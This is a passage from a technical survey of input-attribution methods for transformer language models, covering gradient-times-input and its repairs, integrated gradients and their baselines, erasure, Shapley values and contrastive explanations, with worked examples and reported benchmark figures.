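- **Softmax.** Here they use ordinary gradient-times-input, and accept that some of the share gets lost. A softmax over N zeros outputs 1/N for each, and no input is responsible for that amount.

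The rule for products can give different scores for the same function, depending on how the network groups the multiplications, as You and colleagues show with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The three numbers get 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, and 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Both sets of scores add up to 24. Erasure gives each number 24 under either grouping, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. Ordinary gradient-times-input also gives each number 24, so here it gets every individual effect right, but its scores add up to 72, three times the product.

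You et al. also compared the scores with erasure on BERT classifiers. For short film reviews, holding the attention weights constant gave an average correlation of 0.52 with erasure, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. For longer reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Erasure is only one way to judge these methods, and on grammatical tests of language models, which of the two does better depends on the model.

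### What the repair achieved on classifiers

The original evidence for the repair, from 2022, concerns classifiers rather than next-word prediction. Ali and colleagues replaced every token of a film review with a placeholder, then restored the real tokens, starting with the highest-scoring one. A good explanation should make the probability of the correct class rise early, so they measured the area under the probability curve, where higher is better. SST-2 contains short film reviews and IMDB contains longer ones.

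| Method | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Normalisation factor constant | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the change to normalisation. Changing only the attention heads helped slightly on SST-2 and hurt slightly on IMDB. The repair also made explanations faster. On SST-2, each took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for ordinary gradient-times-input, because the backward pass had less to compute.

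Ordinary gradient-times-input still did far better than random, even though its scores added up to the wrong total. A ranking depends only on the order of the scores, and multiplying them all by a similar factor does not change their order. The failure of completeness is therefore a good reason to distrust the sizes of the scores, but a weaker reason to distrust their ranking.

### Does the repaired score explain the right model?

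The repaired score is an exact account of a linear model, which Golden notes agrees with the transformer only at the input in question and not at nearby inputs. Arras and colleagues likewise point out that methods like LRP simplify the model in order to divide up its logit, a simplification that plain gradients avoid. The plain gradient gives the transformer's correct slope, but its scores add up to the wrong total. The repair corrects the total but makes the slope wrong.

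The normalisation example shows how this can mislead. The repaired score of the embedding (1, 2) is +0.2, so removing it should lower f from 0.6 to 0.4. But removing it leaves (2, 2), whose normalised first entry is 0.71, so f rises. The ordinary score of −0.064 is too small in magnitude but has the right sign. The repaired score is wrong because it keeps the divisor at 5, while removing the embedding shortens the vector to 2.8. The error should be smaller when a vector is the sum of many parts and removing one barely changes its length.

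No single linear model is the correct one, either. Many recent models, including Llama, multiply two branches together inside the feed-forward network. Golden holds one branch constant, which gives all the credit to the other, while *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) splits the credit equally. Both choices preserve the total, so completeness can't be used to decide which is better.

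Testing whether the scores predict what the real transformer does can settle this. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took 100 pairs of prompts in which two people's names swap roles, replaced the output of one internal component with its output from the other prompt, and recorded how the prediction changed. They then estimated the same changes from gradients. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the real changes had a correlation of 0.006 with estimates from plain gradients (the true slope) and 0.956 with estimates from repaired gradients (the linearised version). The experiment swapped internal vectors rather than deleting words, but these were still large changes to a real model.

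## What do integrated gradients add, and at what cost?

Gradient norm and gradient-times-input both rely on the slope at the real input, and that slope can be zero even when the input made all the difference. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient norm and gradient-times-input both give x a score of zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This effect, called saturation, would occur in a language model if "dog" had already raised the logit for "barking" as far as it could, so that a slightly weaker version of its embedding would work just as well. Integrated gradients avoid the problem by also measuring slopes at points where the input is only partly present.

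### From a path to a score

The baseline x′ has one vector for each token, and all the tokens move together from x′ to the real input x. If α is the fraction of the way covered, the score of token i is

score(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ g(i) dα, for α from 0 to 1,

where g(i) is the gradient at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The integral is the average gradient, which software estimates from m evenly spaced points:

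score(i) ≈ (x(i) − x′(i)) · (1/m) Σ g(i), at α = 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1

The last of these points is the real input. When m = 1, it is the only point, and with a zero baseline the formula becomes gradient-times-input.

Suppose that c measures how much of a word's embedding is present, and that the output is f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)². The slope, 2(1 − c), is zero at c = 1, even though the output rises by 1 as c goes from 0 to 1. With five equal steps, the slopes at the end of each step are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, which average 0.8. With 50 steps the average is 0.98, and with m steps it is 1 − 1/m. The estimate is too low because it includes the flat end of the path and leaves out the steep start. Measuring the slope in the middle of each step would give exactly 1 here, but only because the slope is linear in c.

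### Completeness and the other axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients for its mathematical properties because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input.

The main property is completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The proof takes a few lines. Let h(α) be the output at fraction α of the path. By the chain rule,

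h′(α) = Σ g(i) · (x(i) − x′(i)), summed over all tokens.

We integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the scores.

The scores therefore explain a change from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that users can read the scores as shares of the output itself. That can work for a probability but makes no sense for a log-probability, because a log-probability near zero would mean that the model was almost certain of "barking" before it had any input.

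Their axiom of sensitivity requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. Plain gradients fail this at x = 2 in the first example. Integrated gradients pass because features that match the baseline score zero, so by completeness the one that differs gets the whole change in output. A companion axiom, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls "dummy", requires a score of zero for any input that has no effect on the function.

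An explanation method is implementation invariant if it gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Plain gradients have this property, but layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't. In the earlier example of 2 × 3 × 4, AttnLRP's scores depended on which multiplication came first. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give each number a score of 8 in either order, and the scores add up to the product, 24.

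These axioms allow more than one set of scores. Completeness holds for any smooth path between the same endpoints, and different paths divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. But averaging over several paths can also satisfy their axioms and give different scores. In their example, the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients from zero give the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. Raising the inputs from zero one at a time, and averaging over the two possible orders, gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice somewhat subjective. A user who wants to know whether the second input mattered could reasonably object to the 0, since setting either input to zero would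 make the output zero.

### Using the gap to choose the number of steps

Because of completeness, users can check the estimated scores by adding them up and comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′). If the gap is too large, they can add steps. In the one-variable example, the gap is 0.2 with five steps and 0.02 with 50. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total to within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

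A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) increased the number of steps from 50 to 250 for a BERT model that classifies film reviews. The average gap fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but the ranking hardly improved. Deleting the top-scoring fifth of the words lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.352, compared with 0.345 at 50 steps. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) used a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that rates how goal-directed a text is. Their tests of the ranking gave almost identical results for every setting from 50 to 1,000 steps, while the gap kept shrinking up to about 300. Fifty steps may therefore be enough to find the most important words, even if their scores are still inaccurate.

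The gap also can't reveal errors that cancel out. Where the output is flat along the path, each small step adds almost nothing to the total, but it can still add to one token's score and subtract the same amount from another's. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found signs of this in an image classifier. It computed separate scores for the part of the path where the output was still changing and the part where it had levelled off. The scores from the flat part looked much noisier, yet the full scores resembled them more closely than those from the changing part. Averaging along a path therefore reduces the effect of saturation but doesn't remove it.

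A small gap also doesn't show that the baseline was a good choice, because with enough steps the scores add up correctly from any baseline, even a meaningless one.

### What stands for "no information"?

A black image is a valid picture with nothing in it. Text has no obvious equivalent, and researchers have tried several.

- **Zero vectors.** Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, which makes zero the natural limit of unimportance. They concede that a prompt of zero vectors isn't a valid input, since no word has that embedding.
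- **Padding.** This is the filler token that brings texts in a batch to the same length. Enguehard objects that its embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to some words and far from others.
- **Mask.** Models such as BERT learn to fill in words hidden by a mask token, so its embedding has a trained meaning close to "some word is missing here".
- **End-of-text.** GPT-2 has no mask token, and its tokenizer comes without a padding token, so users often substitute the marker that separates documents. The model has seen this token many times in training, but it carries information of its own, namely that a text has ended.

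*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the strongest case for using the mask as the baseline. It studies a diffusion language model, which learns to restore masked tokens at every position, and argues that this training gives the model a learned representation of absence. Models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2 and Llama, have no trained equivalent, and zero vectors and padding are out-of-distribution inputs for them. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of ways to detect and control concepts inside language models, uses the embedding of a single space as the baseline, which is a token the model is familiar with.

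Enguehard compared padding and mask baselines on three models trained to classify short film reviews. The figures below are average drops in the predicted class's probability after deleting the top-scoring fifth of the words, so higher is better.

| Model | Integrated gradients, padding | Integrated gradients, mask | Gradient-times-input, padding run | Gradient-times-input, mask run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
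| DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
| BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

Gradient-times-input has no baseline, so it serves as a control. Its results barely changed between the two runs, which suggests that the baseline caused the large improvement in integrated gradients.

Aghababaei and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about the mask. They compared zero, padding, mask and average-embedding baselines on four sets of texts. The mask consistently did worst, though by a small margin, and the other three were about equal. They chose zero, partly because the model's output was closest to zero at that baseline. Both studies included RoBERTa, though trained for different tasks, so knowing the model isn't enough to tell which baseline is best.

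Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their benchmark partly for this reason. Someone explaining an ordinary prediction doesn't know the correct scores in advance, so they can't use them to tune the baseline. Any token with the same embedding as its baseline scores exactly zero, so an end-of-text baseline can't show whether an end-of-text marker in the prompt mattered.

### What lies between the baseline and the prompt?

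The points along the path are also a problem, because the model's gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real text. For example, the midpoint between zero and the embedding of "dog" is a vector half as long as that embedding, and it doesn't correspond to any word.

Evenly spaced steps can miss much of the change near the start of a path from zero, especially in a model like Llama, whose first normalisation largely cancels changes in an embedding's length. If a vector has a mean square of 1 and ε is 0.00001, the normalised vector reaches 95% of its final length when the path is only 1% complete. With 50 steps, the first measurement comes at 2%, so for this component alone the sum would capture only about 3% of the change. Shorter embeddings would spread the change over more of the path, and later layers also affect the result. Comparing the sum with the actual change would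 at least reveal an error this large.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. Starting from the word's embedding, their method

1. picks an "anchor" from the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table,
2. adjusts the anchor's entries where necessary so that each one keeps moving towards its baseline value, and
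3. repeats the search from that anchor until it has enough points.

Completeness still holds because only the path has changed. The average distance from a point on the path to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to 0.229 on DistilBERT with short film reviews. The new method did better than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine cases across three models and three sets of film reviews. Choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary also helped on DistilBERT, which supports the idea that closeness to real words matters. But the correlation between closeness and one of the test scores averaged only 0.32.

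With this method, adding steps, the usual remedy for a large gap, widens the gap because it extends the search and makes the path longer. Sanyal and Ren instead inserted midpoints between neighbouring points. Doing this three times cut the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the ranking got slightly worse on their log-odds test, which measures how far the predicted class's log-probability falls when padding replaces the top-scoring words.

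Their comparison used a padding baseline. When Enguehard repeated it with a mask baseline, ordinary integrated gradients did better on the log-odds test in all nine cases. The benefit of a more realistic path therefore seems to depend on the baseline, and a better baseline may make such a path unnecessary. However, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) reports that another path through points near real words beat existing methods on almost all its measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

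Enguehard objected to the straight path for a different reason. It changes every word's embedding at once, so a point along it can represent a sentence with a different meaning or no meaning. Sequential Integrated Gradients keeps the rest of the sentence intact and moves one word at a time from the mask embedding to its real embedding. On the log-odds test, this method did better than ordinary integrated gradients with the same mask baseline in eight of nine cases.

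This variant has a close relative that is much cheaper. With the other words fixed, completeness applies to each word separately, so the entries of a word's score add up to

f(x) − f(x with that word masked)

This is an erasure score, with the mask as the replacement. It can be computed exactly, without gradients or integration steps, using one forward pass for the original text and one for each masked word. Enguehard's method then divides all the word scores by a common factor, which doesn't change their order. The integration path is useful only for scoring each entry of an embedding. The equivalence also makes the method's good test results less surprising, since the tests also remove or replace words.

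Computing the same quantity through gradients is slow. Enguehard needed about five days on one graphics processor to explain BERT's predictions for 2,000 longer film reviews, or roughly three and a half minutes per review. Aghababaei and colleagues measured 4.66 seconds per short text for the sequential method and 0.45 for the ordinary one. They found an improvement only on texts of up to about ten tokens, and only on one of their two tests of the ranking.

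### Use on larger models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers much smaller than current language models. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2025 workshop) applied the method to prompts that teach a model a task through worked examples. It reports that the scores reliably captured the influence of individual examples, and that later examples generally scored higher. Methods that don't use gradients had found the same pattern, so it is less likely to be a product of the baseline or the path. Because an example's score partly reflects its place in the prompt, a fair comparison of two examples would try them in both orders.

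*GrAInS* (2025) uses attribution to decide how to steer a model by changing its internal vectors as it runs. It found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. But when *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) removed high-scoring tokens from prompts for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, integrated gradients seldom beat gradient-times-input.

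*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) is a typical application. It asked two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models whether a text came from an evaluation or from real use, and used integrated gradients with a zero baseline to explain the difference between the logits of the two answers. It set the scores of the instructions in its prompt to zero to focus on the text being classified. This is a sensible way to find suspicious words, but it gives up completeness because the discarded scores were part of the total.

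Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, apply integrated gradients inside the model. They score the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately, then multiply the results to trace how one token's vector contributes to another's in the next layer. Integrated gradients are defined for a single number, but each part outputs a vector, so the researchers explain the distance between that vector and its value at the baseline. To check the method, they compared the combined scores with scores computed for the whole layer at once.

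The baseline also mattered here, mainly for attention. Changing it for the feed-forward part altered the average disagreement by about 0.001 at most. For attention, using the receiving token's own vector as the baseline for every token gave the most consistent scores. That baseline forces the receiving token's contribution to itself to be zero, so Suzuki and colleagues also tried estimating that contribution separately. They tested only the smaller BERT model, because running the calculation at every head and layer takes a lot of computation, and they leave large language models to future work.

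### The cost

With m steps, integrated gradients take m forward and m backward passes for each output token. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a forward pass took 0.069 seconds and a backward pass 0.027, for a total of 0.096 seconds. At that rate, 50 steps run one after another would take about 5 seconds, and 300 steps about 29. Explaining each token of a 100-token response separately, with 50 steps per token, would take 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes.

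The steps don't depend on one another, so a computer can process several at once, though this takes more memory. Running them one at a time needs little more memory than a single gradient, but even that can be a lot for a large model. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations, used integrated gradients on smaller models but not on those with 7 billion parameters or more, because of memory limits.

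In practice, researchers use fairly few steps. Liu and colleagues used 20, Suzuki and colleagues typically 32, and the Phi-3 study 50. These may be enough, but the 2017 translation model needed up to 1,000, and there is no reason to assume that a modern language model is easier to integrate. Checking the gap takes only one more forward pass, at the baseline, because the last step already gives the output for the real input.

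## What does erasure measure, and what does it miss?

An erasure score is the difference between two runs of the model, one on the full prompt and one without the token:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without token i)

If the log-probability of "barking" is −1 after the full prompt and −4 when "dog" is missing, "dog" scores 3. A negative score means that "barking" became more likely without the token. Yin and Neubig point out that gradient methods only approximate this change, while erasure measures it directly. Erasure doesn't rely on the model being close to linear.

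Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect erasure to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds the effect of a factor by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. Prompts rarely allow such a clean comparison, because whatever is done with the erased word's position can also affect the prediction.

### Compared with what?

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions about what an input's absence means, and that studies should report them. Researchers have erased words in at least five ways:

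| Variant | What takes the place of "dog" | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Later tokens move up one position |
| Zeroing | A vector of zeros | The empty position still takes part in attention |
| Mask or unknown token | A placeholder | The placeholder has an embedding of its own |
| Blocked attention | Nothing that other positions can read | Nothing, unless the token is the last one |
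| Plausible replacement | Another word, such as "baby" | The prompt has a new meaning |

Deleting "dog" puts "from" in fifth place instead of sixth. GPT-2 then adds a different position vector to "from", so the score combines the effect of removing "dog" with the effect of shifting "from". Llama's attention heads use the distances between tokens, and the deletion brings "from" one position closer to every token that came before "dog".

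Zeroing a token's embedding keeps the other tokens in place, but it is not the same as removing the token. In Llama's first layer, the matching score for a zero vector is 0, which the softmax turns into e⁰ = 1 before dividing by the sum, so the empty position takes some attention weight away from the real words. By the second layer, that position also holds information from "Can you stop the". In GPT-2, zeroing the word's embedding leaves the position vector behind.

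Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, block attention to the token instead. Every head in every layer leaves the token out when computing attention weights, so the weights on the remaining tokens add up to 1. Information moves between positions only through attention, so later positions get exactly the vectors they would have if the token were removed and the others kept their positions.

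The last token of the prompt is an exception because the model predicts "barking" from the vector at "from", which contains the embedding of "from" even if no head attends to it. Deleting "from" removes that embedding, but the model then predicts what follows "Can you stop the dog" instead of what follows "Can you stop the dog from". The last token's erasure score is therefore hard to compare with the other tokens' scores, and gradient-times-input often ranks this token first.

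After an erasure, the model normally recomputes its attention weights. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, also try keeping the weights from the original run, so that the difference comes mainly from the lost content rather than from heads attending elsewhere. With recomputed weights, the erasure score for "stop" includes its effect in making a head attend to "dog", an effect that the repaired gradient score leaves out.

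Bastings and Filippova warn that the probability may also drop because the altered prompt is odd. This is the main argument for replacing words with plausible alternatives.

### Replacing words with other words

An erasure score only makes sense relative to the word that replaces the original. Suppose the probability of "barking" is 0.60 with "dog" in the prompt, 0.55 when "puppy" replaces it, and 0.01 when "bridge" does. Then "dog" scores 0.05 against "puppy" and 0.59 against "bridge", and both scores are correct.

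Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, leave the choice of replacements to RoBERTa. Starting from random scores, their method repeats four steps:

1. Pick 30% of the prompt's tokens at random.
2. Replace them with tokens that RoBERTa predicts for those places.
3. Run the language model and record the drop Δ in the target's probability.
4. Add log((1 + Δ) / (1 − Δ)) to the score of each replaced token, and subtract the same amount from the scores of the rest.

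A drop of 0.6 moves the scores by log 4, or about 1.39. A single step can't show which of the replaced tokens caused the drop, but tokens that matter keep appearing in the groups with large drops. The loop stops when the target remains among the model's top three predictions after RoBERTa's words replace the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens. A softmax then makes the scores positive, so they no longer show whether a word raised or lowered the target's probability.

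Across six models, the loop took 108 to 364 steps on average with replacement words from RoBERTa, and 3,126 to 4,878 with random words from the vocabulary. The prompts averaged 35 to 50 tokens, so even with RoBERTa's words the loop needed more runs than erasing each token once.

Zhao and Shan tested GPT and OPT models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. On prompts built around pairs of related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", ReAGent averaged 5.40 on a measure of how much the predictions changed when high-scoring tokens lost parts of their embeddings. On the same log scale, where random scores get 0, integrated gradients averaged 1.87 and gradient-times-input 1.42. Huang and Chan later showed that this measure removes more of the input when a method's scores are higher on average, so part of a lead like this could come from the size of the scores rather than how well they pick out words.

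*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) tries every token in the vocabulary at the chosen position, so it doesn't have to pick a single replacement. It averages the resulting probabilities of the response, weighting each token by the probability the model assigns it there given the rest of the prompt. The score is the log of the ratio of the response's probability with the original token to this average.

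A negative score then means that the response fits the prompt worse than it would with a typical replacement. Llama 3.2 gave a garbled answer to a prompt that began with the word "Passage", and the second half of that word, "age", scored below zero. The model's top alternative was "entence", and when the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the answer became coherent.

This takes one run per vocabulary entry for every token in the prompt. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, our six-token prompt would need around 300,000 runs. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most likely replacements.

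Covert and colleagues argue that weighting replacements by their probability given the other inputs is the only way of removing an input that agrees with the rules of probability. But this weighting can give a low score to a word the model used. In the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, in the state of", almost nothing except "Francisco" can follow "San", so the model's average output over the replacements is nearly the same as its original output. "Francisco" therefore scores close to zero, even if the model relied on it heavily to predict "California". The score is correct as a measure of how little information the word added, but a cruder replacement may be better for finding out which words the model used.

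### The cost

For a prompt of n tokens, erasure takes n + 1 forward passes, one with the full prompt and one with each token removed. The comparison below covers all four methods for a 1,000-token prompt and one predicted token. The times assume that passes run one after another at the speeds quoted for integrated gradients, so only their ratios are reliable.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Approximate time |
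|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1 | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| Gradient-times-input | 1 | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 5 seconds |
| Erasure | 1,001 | 0 | 69 seconds |

At these speeds, erasure is faster than 50-step integrated gradients for prompts of fewer than about 70 tokens. Its relative speed also improves as the output gets longer. One forward pass gives the probability of every token in a fixed response, so the same 1,001 passes explain every token, while integrated gradients needs a new set of passes for each one. Erasure needs no gradients, so it uses less memory and works even when only the model's output probabilities are available.

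Erasing whole sentences is the simplest way to save time. If the 1,000 tokens form 50 sentences, 51 passes are enough. Software can also reuse the vectors before the erased token, which don't change, and this saves about half the work on average. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a predictor that uses the model's attention weights to estimate the effect of removing tokens.

Liaw and colleagues' method falls between gradients and erasure. They represent the removal of a token by a variable w that runs from 0 (token present) to 1 (token gone), and expand the output as a Taylor series in these variables. The first-order term is a gradient. They use random combinations of the variables to estimate the higher-order terms, which a gradient leaves out. If those terms shrink fast enough, the number of runs depends on the accuracy required but not on the length of the prompt. The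 evidence so far is a small test on Llama 3.2 with a prompt of 12 passages, and Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that erasing each passage may well be faster in that case.

### Five tokens, four methods

A small example shows how the four methods can disagree when every calculation is exact. Five tokens each have the embedding (1, 0), and the output is the sum of

- 2 times token 1's first coordinate,
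- 3 times token 2's second coordinate,
- 1 − (1 − c)², where c is token 3's first coordinate,
- a + b − ab, where a and b are the first coordinates of tokens 4 and 5.

The output is 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4. With zero vectors both as the baseline and as the erased value, the scores are:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
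| Gradient-times-input | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Erasure | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |

Token 1 has a linear effect, so all the methods agree.

Token 2 has the highest gradient norm but scores zero on every other measure. The output is very sensitive to the token's second coordinate, but that coordinate is 0 and contributes nothing. Replacing the embedding with a zero vector also leaves the output unchanged. If we instead replaced it with (1, 1), the output would rise by 3 and the erasure score would be −3. The erasure score therefore depends on the replacement, and the zero in the table comes from comparing this token with a zero vector.

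Token 3 uses the saturated function from the discussion of integrated gradients. Both gradient scores miss its contribution of 1 because the slope at c = 1 is zero, while erasure and integrated gradients capture it. The token also shows the benefit of the higher-order terms that Liaw and colleagues use. With the dial at w, the token contributes 1 − w². The slope of this function is zero at w = 0, so the second-order term, −w², accounts for the whole drop.

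Tokens 4 and 5 are redundant. If either coordinate is 1, a + b − ab equals 1 whatever the other is. Changing one token alone, slightly or completely, therefore has no effect, so gradients and erasure both give zero. Removing both tokens would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients weaken both tokens together, so each still affects the output before the end of the path. At fraction α of the path, the slope for each is 1 − α, which averages 0.5.

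Only integrated gradients add up to 4, the change from the zero baseline. With 50 steps instead of an exact integral, their total would be 3.96.

### Redundancy and interaction

Prompts often repeat information. In "The dog next door is loud. Can you stop the dog from", deleting either "dog" leaves the other, so both might score close to zero even if the model would not predict "barking" without at least one of them.

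It is debatable whether zero is the wrong score. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score for how much information a part of the prompt adds once the model has the rest. Exact duplicates both get zero, which they consider an advantage because nobody can make an instruction look more important by repeating it. In their example, two people tell a visitor to turn left for the café, a third says to turn right, and the visitor turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want the first speaker to get the credit and the second almost none. But under their formula the two identical directions both score zero, so the scores don't explain why the visitor turned left.

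An erasure score of zero is useful to someone shortening a prompt, as long as they remove one passage at a time and recompute the remaining scores after each removal. It is misleading for someone who wants to know what an answer was based on. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses erasure scores to judge whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's training, and it treats passages whose removal has little effect as things the model already knew. If a prompt contained two copies of an essential passage, both would be classified this way, because removing either copy leaves the other in place.

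Interaction causes the opposite error. In the earlier case where "stop" and "dog" work only together, removing either word removes their whole joint effect. Erasure therefore gives each word full credit, and the two scores add up to twice the real effect.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word one score mark both "never" and "fails" as positive. The erasure score for "never" is accurate, since masking it turns the predicted sentiment negative. But a reader who sees "fails" marked as positive learns little about the model, because the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

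### Erasing groups and sharing the credit

The direct way to handle redundancy is to erase several tokens at once. If we suspect that the two mentions of "dog" are redundant, we can check with one extra run that erases both. It is hard to know which groups to try, because a 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 pairs and 2^1,000 groups of all sizes.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, combine the results for all groups into one score per token. If tokens are added to an empty prompt one at a time, a token's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it is added, over all possible orders. With two redundant tokens, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the full prompt and the output for the empty one. For the five tokens above, the scores are 2, 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the same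 as integrated gradients, though the two methods can differ on other functions.

An exact calculation needs a run for every subset of the tokens, which means 64 runs for our six-token prompt, over a million for 20 tokens, and about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000. Sampling random orders makes it feasible, but each order takes about as many runs as ordinary erasure, so 100 orders for a 1,000-token prompt still take around 100,000 runs. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar stored examples and have a much faster exact formula.

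Like erasure, Shapley values also require choosing what replaces a missing word. Sarpong and Commey consider this often the most important choice in the method. Most subsets lack about half the prompt, so far more text is missing than in ordinary erasure.

Sharing the credit hides something that erasure shows. Here are the scores for each of two tokens when either is enough and when both are necessary:

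| Case | Joint effect | Erasure | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | a + b − ab | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | ab | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the correct total, but they can't distinguish the two cases. A separate interaction score can:

f(both) − f(only a) − f(only b) + f(neither)

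This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either token is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when both are needed.

According to Kang and colleagues, methods that check every possible interaction become impractical beyond about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and choosing which inputs to mask to find them. With 100 inputs and interactions of up to five, it still takes about 20,000 runs.

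*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of model runs to roughly a tenth. It relies on the observation that when a large group of inputs interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees are good at learning that pattern, so the method trains trees to predict the model's output for masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. On tasks that included question answering with Llama models, it predicted the effect of new masks about 15% to 25% better than a method with one score per input. It still takes 2,000 runs for 100 inputs, about 20 times as many as erasing each input once.

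## Why explain a predicted word against an alternative?

All the methods so far explain the score of a single word. A high score for "barking" reflects several decisions: the next word should be a verb, end in "-ing", describe something dogs do, and be something a person might want to stop. A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative makes only one decision. Yin and Neubig argue that methods borrowed from classification are less informative for language models because they mix the evidence for all these decisions into one set of scores for the input words.

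Grammar can easily dominate the mixture, which may be why gradient-times-input so often gives the last token the highest score. Yin and Neubig's tests on grammatical sentences show this tendency in GPT-2. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct word, so a perfect score is 1. When the word that settled the grammar came immediately before the prediction, gradient-times-input scored 0.98. When that word was about three words back, as when a name decides between "herself" and "himself", it scored 0.47, compared with 0.72 for random scores. GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, did not show this pattern. Its results on the same two tests were 0.38 and 0.79, so the last-token problem depends on the model.

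Yin and Neubig ask why the model predicted one word, the target, instead of a specific alternative, the foil. When they compared the target "barking" with the foil "crying", "dog" stood out, because crying isn't typical of dogs. With "walking" as the foil, "stop" stood out, because people have less reason to stop a dog from walking. The token "from" fits all three verbs equally well.

### The contrastive formulas

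Let D be the target's logit minus the foil's. For token i, let g(i) be the gradient of the target's logit and h(i) the gradient of the foil's. The contrastive scores are:

- Gradient norm (L1): Σ |g(i,k) − h(i,k)|
- Gradient-times-input: (g(i) − h(i)) · x(i)
- Erasure: D(x) − D(x without token i)
- Integrated gradients: (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ (g(i) − h(i)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

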